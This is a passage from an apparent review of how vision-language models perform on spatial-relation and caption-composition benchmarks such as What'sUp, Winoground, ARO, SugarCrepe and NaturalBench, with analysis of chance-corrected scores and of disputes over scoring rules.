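Of the 18 models tested, the most relevant here is the version of BLIP trained on VQA v2, although Kamath and colleagues do not give its exact score on that dataset. They asked it "Is the mug on the table?", "Is the mug under the table?" and so on, and took as its choice the question for which it gave "yes" the highest probability. BLIP had trained on this kind of question, so its low scores are not due to an unfamiliar task.

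| Test | BLIP | Guessing | BLIP, chance-corrected | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp | 47.8 | 25 | 0.30 | 100.0 |
| COCO-spatial | 62.0 | 50 | 0.24 | 97.3 |
| GQA-spatial | 58.4 | 50 | 0.17 | 99.0 |
| Average | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.25 | 98.8 |

BLIP's raw score was lowest on What'sUp, but after the correction for guessing, its score there was the highest.

The human figures come from 100 examples per test. The annotators, who had all taken a graduate course in language processing, judged whether the correct caption was the obvious choice. The human score therefore measures ambiguity in the examples more than people's ability to do the task, but it does show that the examples have clear right answers.

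Most of the other models did worse than BLIP. The best average, 60.4%, came from a version of XVLM, a model that learns from boxes around objects as well as from whole images. CLIP averaged 41.8%, about the same as guessing, and a larger version scored 41.0%.

Kamath and colleagues took 25 objects from What'sUp and edited the photographs so that each object appeared in red, yellow, green and blue. Four CLIP-type models always chose the right caption from four that differed only in colour, but they averaged 31% on prepositions, so the four-caption format was not CLIP's problem.

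### Pairs and sets

Kamath and colleagues also report pair accuracy, which requires correct answers for both photographs in a pair with opposite prepositions, and set accuracy, which requires correct answers for all four photographs in a set. A model that always chooses "left" over "right" gets half of the photographs in left/right pairs correct but none of the pairs. Each photograph has four captions to choose from, so random guessing gets 25% of single photographs, 6.3% of pairs and 0.4% of sets correct.

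| Model | A: single | A: pairs | A: sets | B: single | B: pairs | B: sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, trained on VQA v2 | 57.8 | 44.2 | 1.9 | 37.7 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| XVLM, trained on COCO | 41.7 | 17.0 | 1.9 | 42.4 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 30.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |

CLIP scored slightly above chance on single photographs and far below it on pairs. Random guessing would get about 13 of the 206 pairs in subset A right, and CLIP got one. It probably chose the same preposition for both photographs in most pairs. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in the errors, and some models chose only one or two prepositions across all the photographs.

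BLIP's scores on subset A have a different explanation. It got 91 of the 206 pairs right but only two of the 103 sets. Each set contains an on/under pair and a left/right pair, so BLIP got exactly one pair right in 87 sets. If its successes had fallen at random, it would have got both right in about 20 sets. Most likely, BLIP could recognise one of these contrasts for most objects and almost never the other. The published figures do not show which one, but they show that its 57.8% score does not reflect a moderate grasp of position in general.

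Extra training helped on everyday photographs but not on What'sUp. Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP on 300,000 examples that they had made in much the same way as COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial. Its score rose from 47.4% to 63.9% on COCO-spatial and from 46.9% to 59.5% on GQA-spatial, but fell from 31.0% to 26.7% on What'sUp. They suggest that the unusual placements in What'sUp may be one reason. If so, CLIP had partly learned where things usually are, which is no help with a dog on a table. (They also found that captions on the web rarely mention position.)

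### Sixty-six relations

What'sUp covers six prepositions, while an earlier test, *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022), covers 66 relations, including "touching", "facing" and "parallel to". In the earlier test, the model receives a photograph and a caption and has to classify the caption as true or false.

To write the captions, annotators looked at two COCO photographs that both contained, for example, a cat and a laptop. They chose a listed relation that was true of one photograph and false of the other. Each caption therefore produced one true example and one false one, so the caption alone reveals little about which label is correct. At least three other people checked each example, and the researchers kept the 10,972 of 12,809 examples on which at least two thirds of the checkers agreed with the original label.

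Two people who labelled 500 of the test examples averaged 95.4%. The best model, LXMERT, scored 70.1%, followed by ViLT at 69.3%, CLIP at 56.0% and VisualBERT at 55.2%. Since guessing gets 50%, the chance-corrected scores are about 0.91 for people and 0.40 for LXMERT.

VisualBERT did little better than guessing on spatial relations. This is unsurprising because, unlike LXMERT and ViLT, it receives only the contents of the image regions, with no explicit record of their positions. The contents may give some hints about position, since a region often includes a little of its surroundings. Despite its weakness on spatial relations, VisualBERT scored 70.37% on VQA v2 in the 2021 tests by Sheng and colleagues, only about three points below UNITER, one of the strongest models in those tests.

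The accuracy of LXMERT and ViLT fell to 61.2% and 63.0% when the test objects had not appeared in the training captions. The models had apparently learned some relations for particular objects. For relations such as "near" and "far from", accuracy fell from almost 75% to chance. The distance meant by "near" depends on the object, since an oven near a person is much closer than a train near a person.

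More training examples of a relation did not make models better at it. The models did worst on relations that depend on which way something faces, where they averaged close to chance.

### Whose left?

A potted plant stands beside a bench that faces the camera. The plant is to the left of the bench for the viewer, but to the right for someone sitting on it. Linguists call the viewer's system a relative frame of reference and the bench's an intrinsic frame. English speakers use both, so a test that accepts only one will mark some reasonable answers wrong.

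Liu and colleagues told annotators to label a caption true if it was true in either the viewer's or the object's frame of reference. They found that 84% of the 616 true captions about left and right were true only in the viewer's frame, 11% only in the object's, and 5% in both. The object's frame was more common when the caption mentioned a person than when it did not (16% against 9%).

This labelling rule makes the test only slightly harder. A model that always used the viewer's frame would correctly judge about 89% of the true left/right captions, and it could correctly judge all the false ones, because a false caption is false in both frames. If half of the captions are true, it could score about 94%. ViLT scored 54.2% on left and right, so choosing the wrong frame was not its main problem. After first being trained to predict which frame a caption used, it scored 59.2%, although it remained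 poor at identifying the frame.

What'sUp always uses the viewer's frame of reference. Some of its photographs show chairs and armchairs, which have their own left and right, so a model that used the chair's frame would get some answers wrong. But the people who checked the What'sUp examples found no ambiguity in them, and the choice of frame doesn't affect the COCO-spatial captions about which half of the picture something is in. BLIP scored only 63.6% on those captions, where guessing would score 50%.

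### The same relation in different words

If a blender is to the left of a cupcake, the cupcake is to the right of the blender, so a model that can state one relation should be able to state the other. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with TableTest, a set of rendered pictures of objects side by side on a table. TableTest uses 64 objects and has a picture of each of the 4,032 (64 × 63) ordered pairs.

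The researchers asked three open models (InstructBLIP, Llama 3.2 and Idefics2) about left and right in eight ways. All three could name at least 96% of the objects when the objects were shown one at a time. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent, where A and B stand for the objects' names.

| Task | Guessing | InstructBLIP | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false: A is to the left of B | 50 | 50 | 86 | 95 |
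| Choose a true statement from four | 50 | 16 | 86 | 84 |
| Choose a false statement from four | 50 | 38 | 44 | 43 |
| Is A to the left of or to the right of B? | 50 | 51 | 98 | 85 |
| The same, with "inside of" as a third option | 33 | 31 | 97 | 90 |
| The ___ is to the left of the ___ | – | 36 | 26 | 39 |
| The ___ is on the left side of the table | – | 47 | 88 | 89 |
| A is to the ___ of B | – | 52 | 74 | 84 |

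(InstructBLIP's 16% is doubtful. Khemlani and colleagues also report that it chose a statement with "right" in 93% of trials and one that named the right-hand object first in 84%, and most such statements would be true.)

Llama 3.2 answered 98% of the direct left-or-right questions correctly, so it could get the relation from the picture. But when it had to use the picture to fill in both objects, it was right only 26% of the time. When the researchers replaced the picture with a one-sentence description of which object was on which side, Llama filled in both blanks correctly 96% of the time, so it could follow the instruction.

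The last row shows the "always left" habit. InstructBLIP was correct 92% of the time when the missing word was "left" and 12% when it was "right". It probably wrote "left" almost every time, though its 52% average looks like random guessing.

In What'sUp, Kamath and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP on photographs from subset B, asking which object was behind the other. The models averaged 52% when the captions used the word "behind" (chance is 50%) and 67% when they said that one object was "in the background". A low score with one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect a relation. Nor does a high score show much about whether the model can use the relation in other tasks.

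### Basic relations in 2026

Small open models now do well on the What'sUp photographs. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models on subset B, the photographs of objects in front of, behind, left of and right of each other. A model had to choose the right answer for every possible order of the options, which meant being right twice with two options, six times with three and 24 times with four.

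Under this rule, Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, scored 96.4% with two options and 92.2% with three. The older Qwen2-VL-7B scored 99.0% and 97.5%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses CLIP as its image encoder, scored 16.6% with three options. These are the scores before the extra training that Ma and colleagues propose, calculated by subtracting the gains they report from the scores after training. In 2023, BLIP chose the right caption for only 37.7% of these photographs, with four options and no need to repeat its answer.

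However, models still make mistakes on basic relations. The models in the study averaged 74.2% on subset A's on/under photographs when choosing among four options. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.0% on rendered scenes of a sphere and a cube, with all four directions as options. Its accuracy on single questions must be higher, since one wrong answer across the 24 orders of the options counts as a failure.

Some of the remaining errors depend on which answer options are offered. A model might correctly choose "left" over "right" every time, but switch to "behind" when that is added as a third option. Ma and colleagues collected 55 combinations of model, scene type and options in which accuracy was perfect with two options and dropped by at least 80 points when a third direction was added. The average drop was 97.8 points, compared with 16.7 points when the third option was an irrelevant word such as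 "violin". The researchers picked these 55 cases because they were extreme, so the cases are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They show that a model can fail a four-way test of position even if it answers the two-way version perfectly.

Researchers still use the What'sUp photographs to study image-caption matchers. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (November 2026) also illustrates a risk in making matched pictures by editing. In one of its tests, a matcher has to prefer a photograph to a flipped copy. A version of CLIP scored 68.9% for above and below, but it still scored 66.0% with a wrong caption, so nearly all of its success came from preferring photographs that were the right way up.

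### Several relations at once

Tests that combine relations are much harder for current models. *SATURN* (Kamali, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) introduces 3D FORCE, a benchmark built from rendered scenes, with questions that can involve several relations, several camera views and more than one frame of reference. The best general models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3.1 Pro (released in February 2026), scored 57.6–57.8%.

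This overall score combines two tasks. In the first, the model has to determine whether the objects in the images are arranged as described. In the second, it has to draw a box around the object described.

| Model | Yes/no task | Box task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.2 | 1.5 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.2 | 0.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.4 | 6.9 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3 | 47.9 | 57.6 |
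| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.9 | 48.3 | 57.8 |
| SATURN | 85.9 | 81.2 | 82.9 |

The four general models are within four points of each other on the yes/no task, so their very different overall scores come almost entirely from the box task. Some of that difference probably has nothing to do with spatial relations. Qwen3-VL-235B scored below chance on the box task, although it draws accurate boxes in another benchmark described below. It may have used a different coordinate system from the test's. The yes/no scores are a better comparison, and they are only about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

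SATURN, Kamali and colleagues' own system, estimates the position and orientation of each object in three dimensions, then runs a short program that combines the relations. It scored 95.9% when given the true positions and orientations, so nearly all the questions can be answered from the scene.

On the box task, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80% when a description contained no relations and 33% when it contained six. The first score reflects how well it can find and box an object at all. The 47-point difference roughly indicates how much difficulty the relations add, though the six-relation descriptions were also more complicated in structure.

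In *MultihopSpatial*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline on real photographs. Ten trained annotators wrote 4,500 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A question can involve up to three steps, such as finding the round cups, keeping those on the right and choosing the furthest. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of 37 models, at 64.7%. Averaged over the two viewpoints in the test, it got 80% of one-step questions right, 59% of two-step questions and 55% of three-step questions. Corrected for chance, these scores are 0.73, 0.45 and 0.41, so most of the decline came with the second step.

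The models also had to draw a box around the object they chose. When an answer counted only if its box sufficiently overlapped the correct one, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 40.6%, and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning fell from 57.9% to 11.5%. Lee and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign that multiple-choice scores hide a lack of spatial grounding. For some models, poor box-drawing is at least as likely an explanation. When they chose the right answer, Qwen3-VL-235B's boxes overlapped the correct ones by 71% on average, and those of GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning by 29%, yet GPT-5.2 chose the right answer more often.

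The lowest multiple-choice scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning scored 19.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the answer format or some systematic bias must have lowered its score.

### Other viewpoints and open answers

Even models that do well from the camera's position do worse when the frame of reference changes. On the 3D FORCE box task, Qwen3.5-35B scored 62% when the description used a single camera's view and 33% when it used an object's own left and right. SATURN, which calculates the frame explicitly, fell less, from 86% to 74%.

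*Show, Don't Tell* (July 2026) includes a comparison of GPT-5.4 with people. GPT-5.4 answered 43% of the questions about relations correctly and 31% of those about perspective, while people scored 89% and 91%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 35 questions of each kind, but gaps of 46 and 60 points are far too large to be due to chance. On navigation questions, GPT-5.4 and people both scored 83%.

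Some of the difficulty in other tests comes from the questions or the marking. *SpatiaLab* (2026) has 1,400 questions about everyday scenes, covering depth, orientation, size and navigation as well as relative position. When models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, GPT-5-mini did best, with 40.9%, but people scored only 64.9%. The model's 59-point shortfall from a perfect score therefore overstates its gap with people, which is 24 points.

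Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, avoided describing positions in words by showing models two views of the same room. In the second view, they replaced one object with its image from a third view. The room and the object stayed the same, but the object now appeared at an angle that was impossible given the change of viewpoint. Letters marked the objects in the first view, and the model had to name the one that did not fit.

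People identified the object in 84.8% of the 615 pairs, and GPT-5, the best single model, did so in 34.2%. Guessing would have scored 7.9%, so the chance-corrected scores are 0.83 for people and 0.29 for GPT-5. This task is harder than saying where a mug is, because the model has to work out how the object should look from the second position. Cutting and pasting can also leave faint traces, such as shading that doesn't match, and people may have noticed these more often than the models did.

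More reasoning did not help GPT-5. It scored 34.2% with low reasoning effort, 31.4% with medium and 30.2% with high. With 615 pairs, a difference of four points could easily be chance, so the results do not show that thinking longer made it worse. But if GPT-5 had noticed the relevant details and only needed more time to compare them, its score should have gone up.

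## Matching captions that share the same words, and the dispute over scoring

The captions in What'sUp differ only in the preposition. A stricter test uses captions with the same words in a different order. Swapping the two nouns in "the tree is in the shopping cart" changes the meaning, but a model that ignores word order cannot tell the two captions apart.

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 items of this kind. Each item has two images and two captions, and each caption fits one image better than the other. Four annotators with experience in linguistics and vision-language research wrote the captions and found photographs for them in the Getty Images library.

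A model scores how well each caption fits each image, which gives four scores per item. Thrush and colleagues then mark the item in three ways:

- The item passes the text score if, for both images, the right caption scores higher than the wrong one.
- It passes the image score if, for both captions, the right image scores higher than the wrong one.
- It passes the group score if it passes both the text score and the image score.

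Random guessing passes the text score 25% of the time, because two separate comparisons must both be right, and the same goes for the image score. To pass the group score, both right combinations of caption and image must score higher than both wrong ones. With random scores, the top two combinations are equally likely to be any of six possible pairs, only one of which is right, so the chance of passing is 1/6, or 16.7%.

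| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| FLAVA | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| LXMERT | 19.25 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| VisualBERT | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

No model in the study reached chance on the group score, although VinVL, LXMERT and VisualBERT had all scored between 70% and 78% on VQA v2 after training on it.

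Scores this far below chance cannot come from random guessing. A model that scores the same image higher for both captions will always fail the image score. Thrush and colleagues suspect this happened on items whose two images came from the same photo series, where most models had a group score of zero. CLIP did something similar on What'sUp when it chose the same preposition for both photographs in a pair. A group score below chance is therefore a sign of strong fixed preferences, but it doesn't show that the model is completely insensitive to word order.

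The human figure comes from crowdworkers who saw one image and one caption at a time, as the models did, and said whether they matched. The human score for each pair was the share of workers who said yes. Judging one pair at a time made some items very hard. All ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" both for a child looking through the glass and for a child holding it at their side. Thrush and colleagues expect that people would do substantially better if they saw both images and both captions together.

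### What the items require besides word order

Some Winoground items are hard for other reasons. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) sorted the items by what it takes to solve them. In 38 items, the decisive detail is small, blurred or in the background, and CLIP's image and group scores on these were zero. Another 56 have unusual images, and 50 have unusual captions, such as "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) reports that 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning. One such item depends on knowing that lizards are cold-blooded and polar bears warm-blooded.

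Other items need no composition, because the swapped words change meaning altogether, as in "banana split". CLIP beat chance on all three scores only in this group. The models also did badly on the 171 items that had none of these complications, so knowledge and fine detail explain only some of the failures.

Diwan and colleagues also had models search all 800 captions for the one that matched each image. A model that recognised everything in the pictures but ignored word order should usually rank an item's two captions first and second. CLIP ranked the right caption in the top two for 47.9% of the images and LXMERT for only 6.9%. LXMERT's group score of 4% is therefore poor evidence about composition, since LXMERT seldom linked an image to the right set of words. Diwan and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data may matter, because LXMERT had trained on about 180,000 different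 images and CLIP on 400 million.

To test whether the shared words were the main obstacle, they added automatic paraphrases so that the captions in an item used different words. CLIP's group score rose only from 9.50% to 9.75%. They conclude that the models probably struggle mainly to connect differences between captions to differences between images. But the paraphrases were imperfect, and one turned a cat on a screen into a lion, so better paraphrases might have helped more.

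### Captions as bags of words

With only 400 items of many kinds, Winoground reveals little about any one skill. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test with more than 50,000 cases, called ARO (attribution, relation and order). Most cases use photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have listed the objects, attributes and relations. For each photograph, a model has to choose between two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". For attributes, the wrong caption swaps the two descriptions, so that a crouched cat and an open door become an open cat and a crouched door.

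| Model | Spatial relations | Verbs | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 66 | 56 | 88 |
| CLIP | 56 | 61 | 62 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Two further tasks mix a photograph's real caption with four scrambled versions of it. BLIP scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, although it had done well on attributes.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say such models behave like bags of words, treating a caption as a collection of words in no particular order. The researchers attribute this to training. CLIP and similar models learn by picking the right caption for an image out of a large batch, in which the other captions usually describe unrelated scenes. If only one caption in the batch mentions a horse and grass, the model can find it without working out that the horse is eating the grass. As evidence, the researchers scrambled the words of all the captions in two standard search tests,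 and most models lost only a little accuracy. Cutting the images into pieces and rearranging them also lowered accuracy only a little.

The bag-of-words description doesn't fit every result. A bag-of-words model would give both captions in a pair the same score and end up at 50%. FLAVA scored 25% on relations, so it must have responded to word order, but it usually preferred the wrong caption. BLIP gave the caption in which the grass eats the horse a probability of 81%. Both models distinguished between the captions but failed to connect the difference correctly to the picture.

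To fix this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added word-swapped captions and very similar images to CLIP's training, so that it could no longer succeed by recognising words alone. Its scores on relations and attributes improved substantially.

### Wrong captions that read oddly

A person or a language model can reject the caption "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing a photograph. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this weakness in ARO and two similar benchmarks, CREPE and VL-CheckList, using two programs that never received an image. One, Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. Choosing the caption with the higher rating beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of the ten tasks.

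Their replacement, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 cases, each with one COCO photograph, a right caption and a wrong one. They made it in three steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrote each right caption into a wrong one, with instructions to keep it sensible and grammatical.
2. People removed rewritten captions that were still true of the photograph.
3. A program compared the two captions' ratings for plausibility and grammar, and discarded cases until the right caption had the better rating no more often than the wrong one.

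After the third step, the text-only programs scored 49–50%. The table shows Vera's scores alongside those of people, a standard CLIP model and the best CLIP model for each type of change.

| Change in the wrong caption | People | Vera, text only | Standard CLIP | Best CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 100 | 49 | 91 | 97 |
| Attribute replaced | 99 | 50 | 80 | 88 |
| Relation replaced | 97 | 49 | 69 | 75 |
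| Object added | 99 | 49 | 77 | 93 |
| Attribute added | 99 | 50 | 69 | 86 |
| Two objects swapped | 99 | 49 | 61 | 67 |
| Two attributes swapped | 100 | 49 | 64 | 75 |

CLIP is good at detecting when a caption mentions an object that isn't in the image. It does worst on swaps, where the wrong caption rearranges the same objects and attributes, the type of change most similar to Winoground. The standard CLIP model's chance-corrected scores on swaps are only 0.23 and 0.28.

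SugarCrepe also shows that much of the apparent benefit of training on swapped captions was not real. On swaps made by the old method, this training raised CLIP's score from 71.6% to 94.5%. On SugarCrepe's swaps, it raised the score from 63.3% to 76.2%, but ordinary training on the same photographs raised it to 70.8%, so the swapped captions themselves added about five points. The rest of the improvement on the old test probably came from learning to spot strange sentences.

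The flaw in ARO affects high scores much more than low ones. A model can get a high score by rejecting odd sentences, so a high score does not prove that it used the image. But CLIP did badly on relations even though the text alone often gave the answer away, so its low scores remain good evidence that it makes little use of word order. Winoground does not have this flaw. Each caption is right for one of the item's two images and wrong for the other, so a program that is given only the text picks the same caption both times and fails the item.

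### Pairs chosen because CLIP confuses them

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), a test built from images that a model fails to distinguish. The researchers searched large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically (similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, a network trained on images without text, encodes quite differently (similarity below 0.6). They then wrote a question about the visible difference in each pair, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The test has 150 pairs and 300 questions, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%.

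People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. All the models except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. The human figure appears to be for single questions rather than pairs, which makes the gap look slightly too large. People would get about 92% of the pairs right if their errors were independent.

The low scores are partly explained by how the pairs were selected, as with the adversarial questions in AdVQA. LLaVA-1.5, one of the models that did badly, receives its images through the same CLIP encoder that the researchers used to find the pairs. Its failures show that CLIP's confusions carry over into a model built on CLIP, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

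A companion test, MMVP-VLM, turns the questions into captions for matchers. It has 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of difference, including orientation, position, counting and colour. The standard large CLIP model matched 19.3% of the pairs, and the best of ten matchers matched 39.3%. Larger models and more training data clearly helped only with colour and the state an object is in. No model got more than five of the 15 position pairs right.

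*NaturalBench*, on which OpenAI's o3 trailed people by 37 points when only fully correct groups counted, also uses image-caption pairs that matching models confused. The answer to each question changes with the photograph, and the questions about any one photograph have different answers.

The alternation protects the test well against guessing from the text. After training on half of the questions and answers without the images, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on the other half. On six older benchmarks, the same kind of training had let it beat chance and sometimes match a model trained with the images. On NaturalBench, models were worse at judging which way something faces than whether it is near, far, on top or to the right.

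### Scoring the pairing as a whole

By 2025, several independent tests had found that models were bad at telling apart similar scenes with similar descriptions. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the scoring method partly explains these results. They point out that the group score requires every comparison within an item to be correct, and propose checking only whether the model scores the correct pairing of images and captions as a whole above the alternatives.

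Suppose a model gives these scores to an item:

| | "a mug in some grass" | "some grass in a mug" | Preference for the mug-in-grass caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a mug in grass | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Photograph of grass in a mug | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The model gives "a mug in some grass" the higher score for both photographs, so it fails the text score. It also gives the photograph of grass in a mug the higher score for both captions, so it fails the image score and the group score. But it passes the item under the matching score, because the right pairing totals 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62 and the wrong one totals 0.28 + 0.33 = 0.61.

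The last column shows what each rule requires. To pass the text score, the model's preference for the mug-in-grass caption must be positive for the first photograph and negative for the second. To pass the matching score, the preference only has to be larger for the first photograph than for the second. The matching score therefore measures whether the picture shifts the model's preference in the right direction, even if the shift is too small to change the model's choice.

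It is also much easier to pass by luck. There are only two ways to pair two images with two captions, and with random scores each is equally likely to have the higher total. The probability of passing by chance is therefore 1/2, compared with 1/6 for the group score.

Zhu and colleagues applied both rules to GPT-4.1, CLIP and SigLIP, a newer matcher similar to CLIP. For GPT-4.1, they scored each image and caption with VQAScore, which is based on the probability the model assigns to the answer "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes. The table gives their Winoground results, with chance-corrected scores added.

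| Model | Group score | Corrected | Matching score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 0.64 | 91.38 | 0.83 |
| SigLIP, large | 13.00 | −0.04 | 69.50 | 0.39 |
| SigLIP, base | 10.25 | −0.08 | 67.00 | 0.34 |
| CLIP | 7.25 | −0.11 | 60.00 | 0.20 |
| People | 85.50 | 0.83 | – | – |

Part of each increase comes from the higher chance level. Correcting for this reduces the gain for the base version of SigLIP from 57 points to 42, which is still large and supports the main point in *Test-Time Matching*. With no information about which caption belonged to which image, these matchers would score 50% under the matching rule. CLIP scores 60%, and the ten-point difference is about twice the 95% margin of error for guesses on 400 items. This weak ability isn't visible in CLIP's group score, which is below chance.

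### Whether GPT-4.1 beat people

Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first Winoground result above the estimated human performance of 85.5%. But only the human figure is a group score, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Both come to 0.83 when corrected for chance, which makes them tied, though the comparison is still uneven.

Neither study scored people by the matching rule, but the published human scores give a minimum. An item that passes the text score always passes the matching score, because adding the text score's two comparisons gives the matching condition. The same is true of the image score. People passed the text score on 89.5% of items, the image score on 88.5% and both on 85.5%. They therefore passed at least one on 89.5 + 88.5 − 85.5 = 92.5% of items, so their matching score must be at least 92.5%.

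Under the same rule, people score at least 92.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 91.38%, a difference of only four or five items out of 400. It is fair to call GPT-4.1 roughly equal to these crowdworkers at pairing, though not better. Under the group score, it was 16 points behind them.

### What the matching rule supplies

The matching rule relies on each caption belonging to exactly one of the two images, which is information a model would not normally have. Someone who shows a model one photograph and asks whether it contains a mug in some grass has no second photograph for comparison. In the example above, the model would score the wrong caption higher for the photograph of grass in a mug, and the smaller margin would not help the person asking.

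For some items, it is fair to give a model this extra information. Diwan and colleagues found items in which a caption describes both images acceptably, or neither quite accurately, so the right answer is clear only when both pairs are visible. A model that judged each combination of caption and image perfectly, but separately, could fail such an item under the group score. If models are allowed to compare the pairs, people should be too.

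Zhu and colleagues also defend their rule by arguing that a matching score can always be turned into an equally high group score. Once a model has chosen a pairing, they can train it on that pairing until it also passes the group score. This is true, but the training adds no evidence of visual ability, because it only stores an answer that the model reached with the help of the one-to-one rule.

*NaturalBench* includes a similar adjustment. It shifts the threshold between a model's two possible answers so that the model gives each answer exactly twice within each group of four. This raised GPT-4o's group accuracy from 40.5% to 75.6%. It also raised chance accuracy from 1/16 to 1/6, because the model only has to pick the right two of four, but the chance-corrected score still nearly doubled, from 0.37 to 0.71. *NaturalBench* takes this as a sign that models often fail because they favour certain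 answers, such as "yes". It also acknowledges that the adjustment violates the original task of answering one question about one image, and it does not present the higher figures as the models' ordinary performance. It seems right to treat matching scores the same way.

### Separating image preferences from caption choices

A correction that uses less outside information gives a clearer picture of CLIP. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) removes what the two members of a pair share before comparing the scores. A standard CLIP model's group score on Winoground rose from 9.0% to 31.0%, while its text score stayed at 31.0%. Group scores rose by 21 to 27 points for all five models in the study.

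Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Subtracting the average of an image's two caption scores from each of them removes any general tendency to score one image higher than the other. It doesn't change which caption scores higher for a given image, so the text score stays the same. But any item that passes the text score now passes the image score too, because for each image the right caption is above zero and the wrong one is below. The group score therefore rises to match the text score.

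So favouring one image over the other accounted for 22 of the 91 points that CLIP had lost on the group score. In the other 69% of items, CLIP chose the wrong caption for at least one image, which the correction cannot change. Guessing passes the text score 25% of the time, so CLIP's text score of 31% is only 0.08 after correction for chance. CLIP is somewhat sensitive to word order, as its matching score also shows, but rarely enough to choose the right caption for both images.

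### Training on the test without its answers

Zhu and colleagues also used the matching rule for training, in a procedure they call Test-Time Matching. The model pairs the images and captions in every test item, and the program keeps only the items where the chosen pairing outscores every other by a wide margin. At first, these are typically 15–30% of the items. The program trains the model on these pairings as if they were correct, then lowers the required margin and repeats the process until it covers nearly the whole test.

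This raised the base SigLIP model's matching score from 67.0% to 72.5% on Winoground and from 81.5% to 89.4% on MMVP-VLM. Zhu and colleagues describe the MMVP-VLM result as surpassing GPT-4.1's 88.5%, but the two models differ by about one pair out of 135, and GPT-4.1 had not trained on the test items.

Test-Time Matching also improved accuracy on What'sUp, by up to 85.7% relative to the original score, even though the matching rule offers no advantage there. Each What'sUp item has a single photograph, so there is nothing to pair up and the group and matching scores are the same. Evidently, the model's more confident answers were right often enough for it to learn something from them about the rest. This is a useful result about training, but it describes a model that has adapted to a particular test, and researchers usually want to know how well a model handles pictures it has had no chance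 to study.

### How far the claim about composition still holds

The early finding that models did no better than chance on Winoground no longer holds, and it takes no new scoring rule to show this. Under the original group score, the best result for GPT-4V with specially designed prompts was 58.75%, and GPT-4.1 reached 69.75% in 2025. On ColorSwap, a similar test in which the captions swap the colours of objects, GPT-4.1's group score was 91.08%. A model that could not combine words and objects would not get such results. (Winoground has been public since 2022, so some of its items may have been in GPT-4.1's training data.)

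The matching score helps explain GPT-4.1's remaining errors. The model failed the group score on about 121 of the 400 Winoground items, but on about 86 of these, or 71%, it still scored the correct pairing higher. Random guessing would do so on 40% of the items where it failed the group score. On many of these items, GPT-4.1 had therefore detected the difference between the two scenes, but its scores for single image-caption combinations were not reliable enough to get every comparison right.

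Newer models are harder to score in this way. VQAScore needs the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. GPT-5 did not provide these in September 2025, so Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1. Tests such as *NaturalBench* avoid this problem because they need only an ordinary reply. They also measure what a user would get, which is the answer to one question about one picture.

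## What models encode about position and where it comes from

On many of the Winoground items where GPT-4.1 failed the group score, it still gave the correct pairing the higher total, so a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks information about how a scene is arranged. A model that names the mug and the table but gets their arrangement wrong could be failing for three reasons. Its training text may contain too little about position, in which case better text would help. The image encoder may lose the arrangement before the rest of the model can use it, in which case a better encoder would help. Or the arrangement may be encoded but not used when the model answers, in which case the model needs training to use it.

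### Captions rarely mention position

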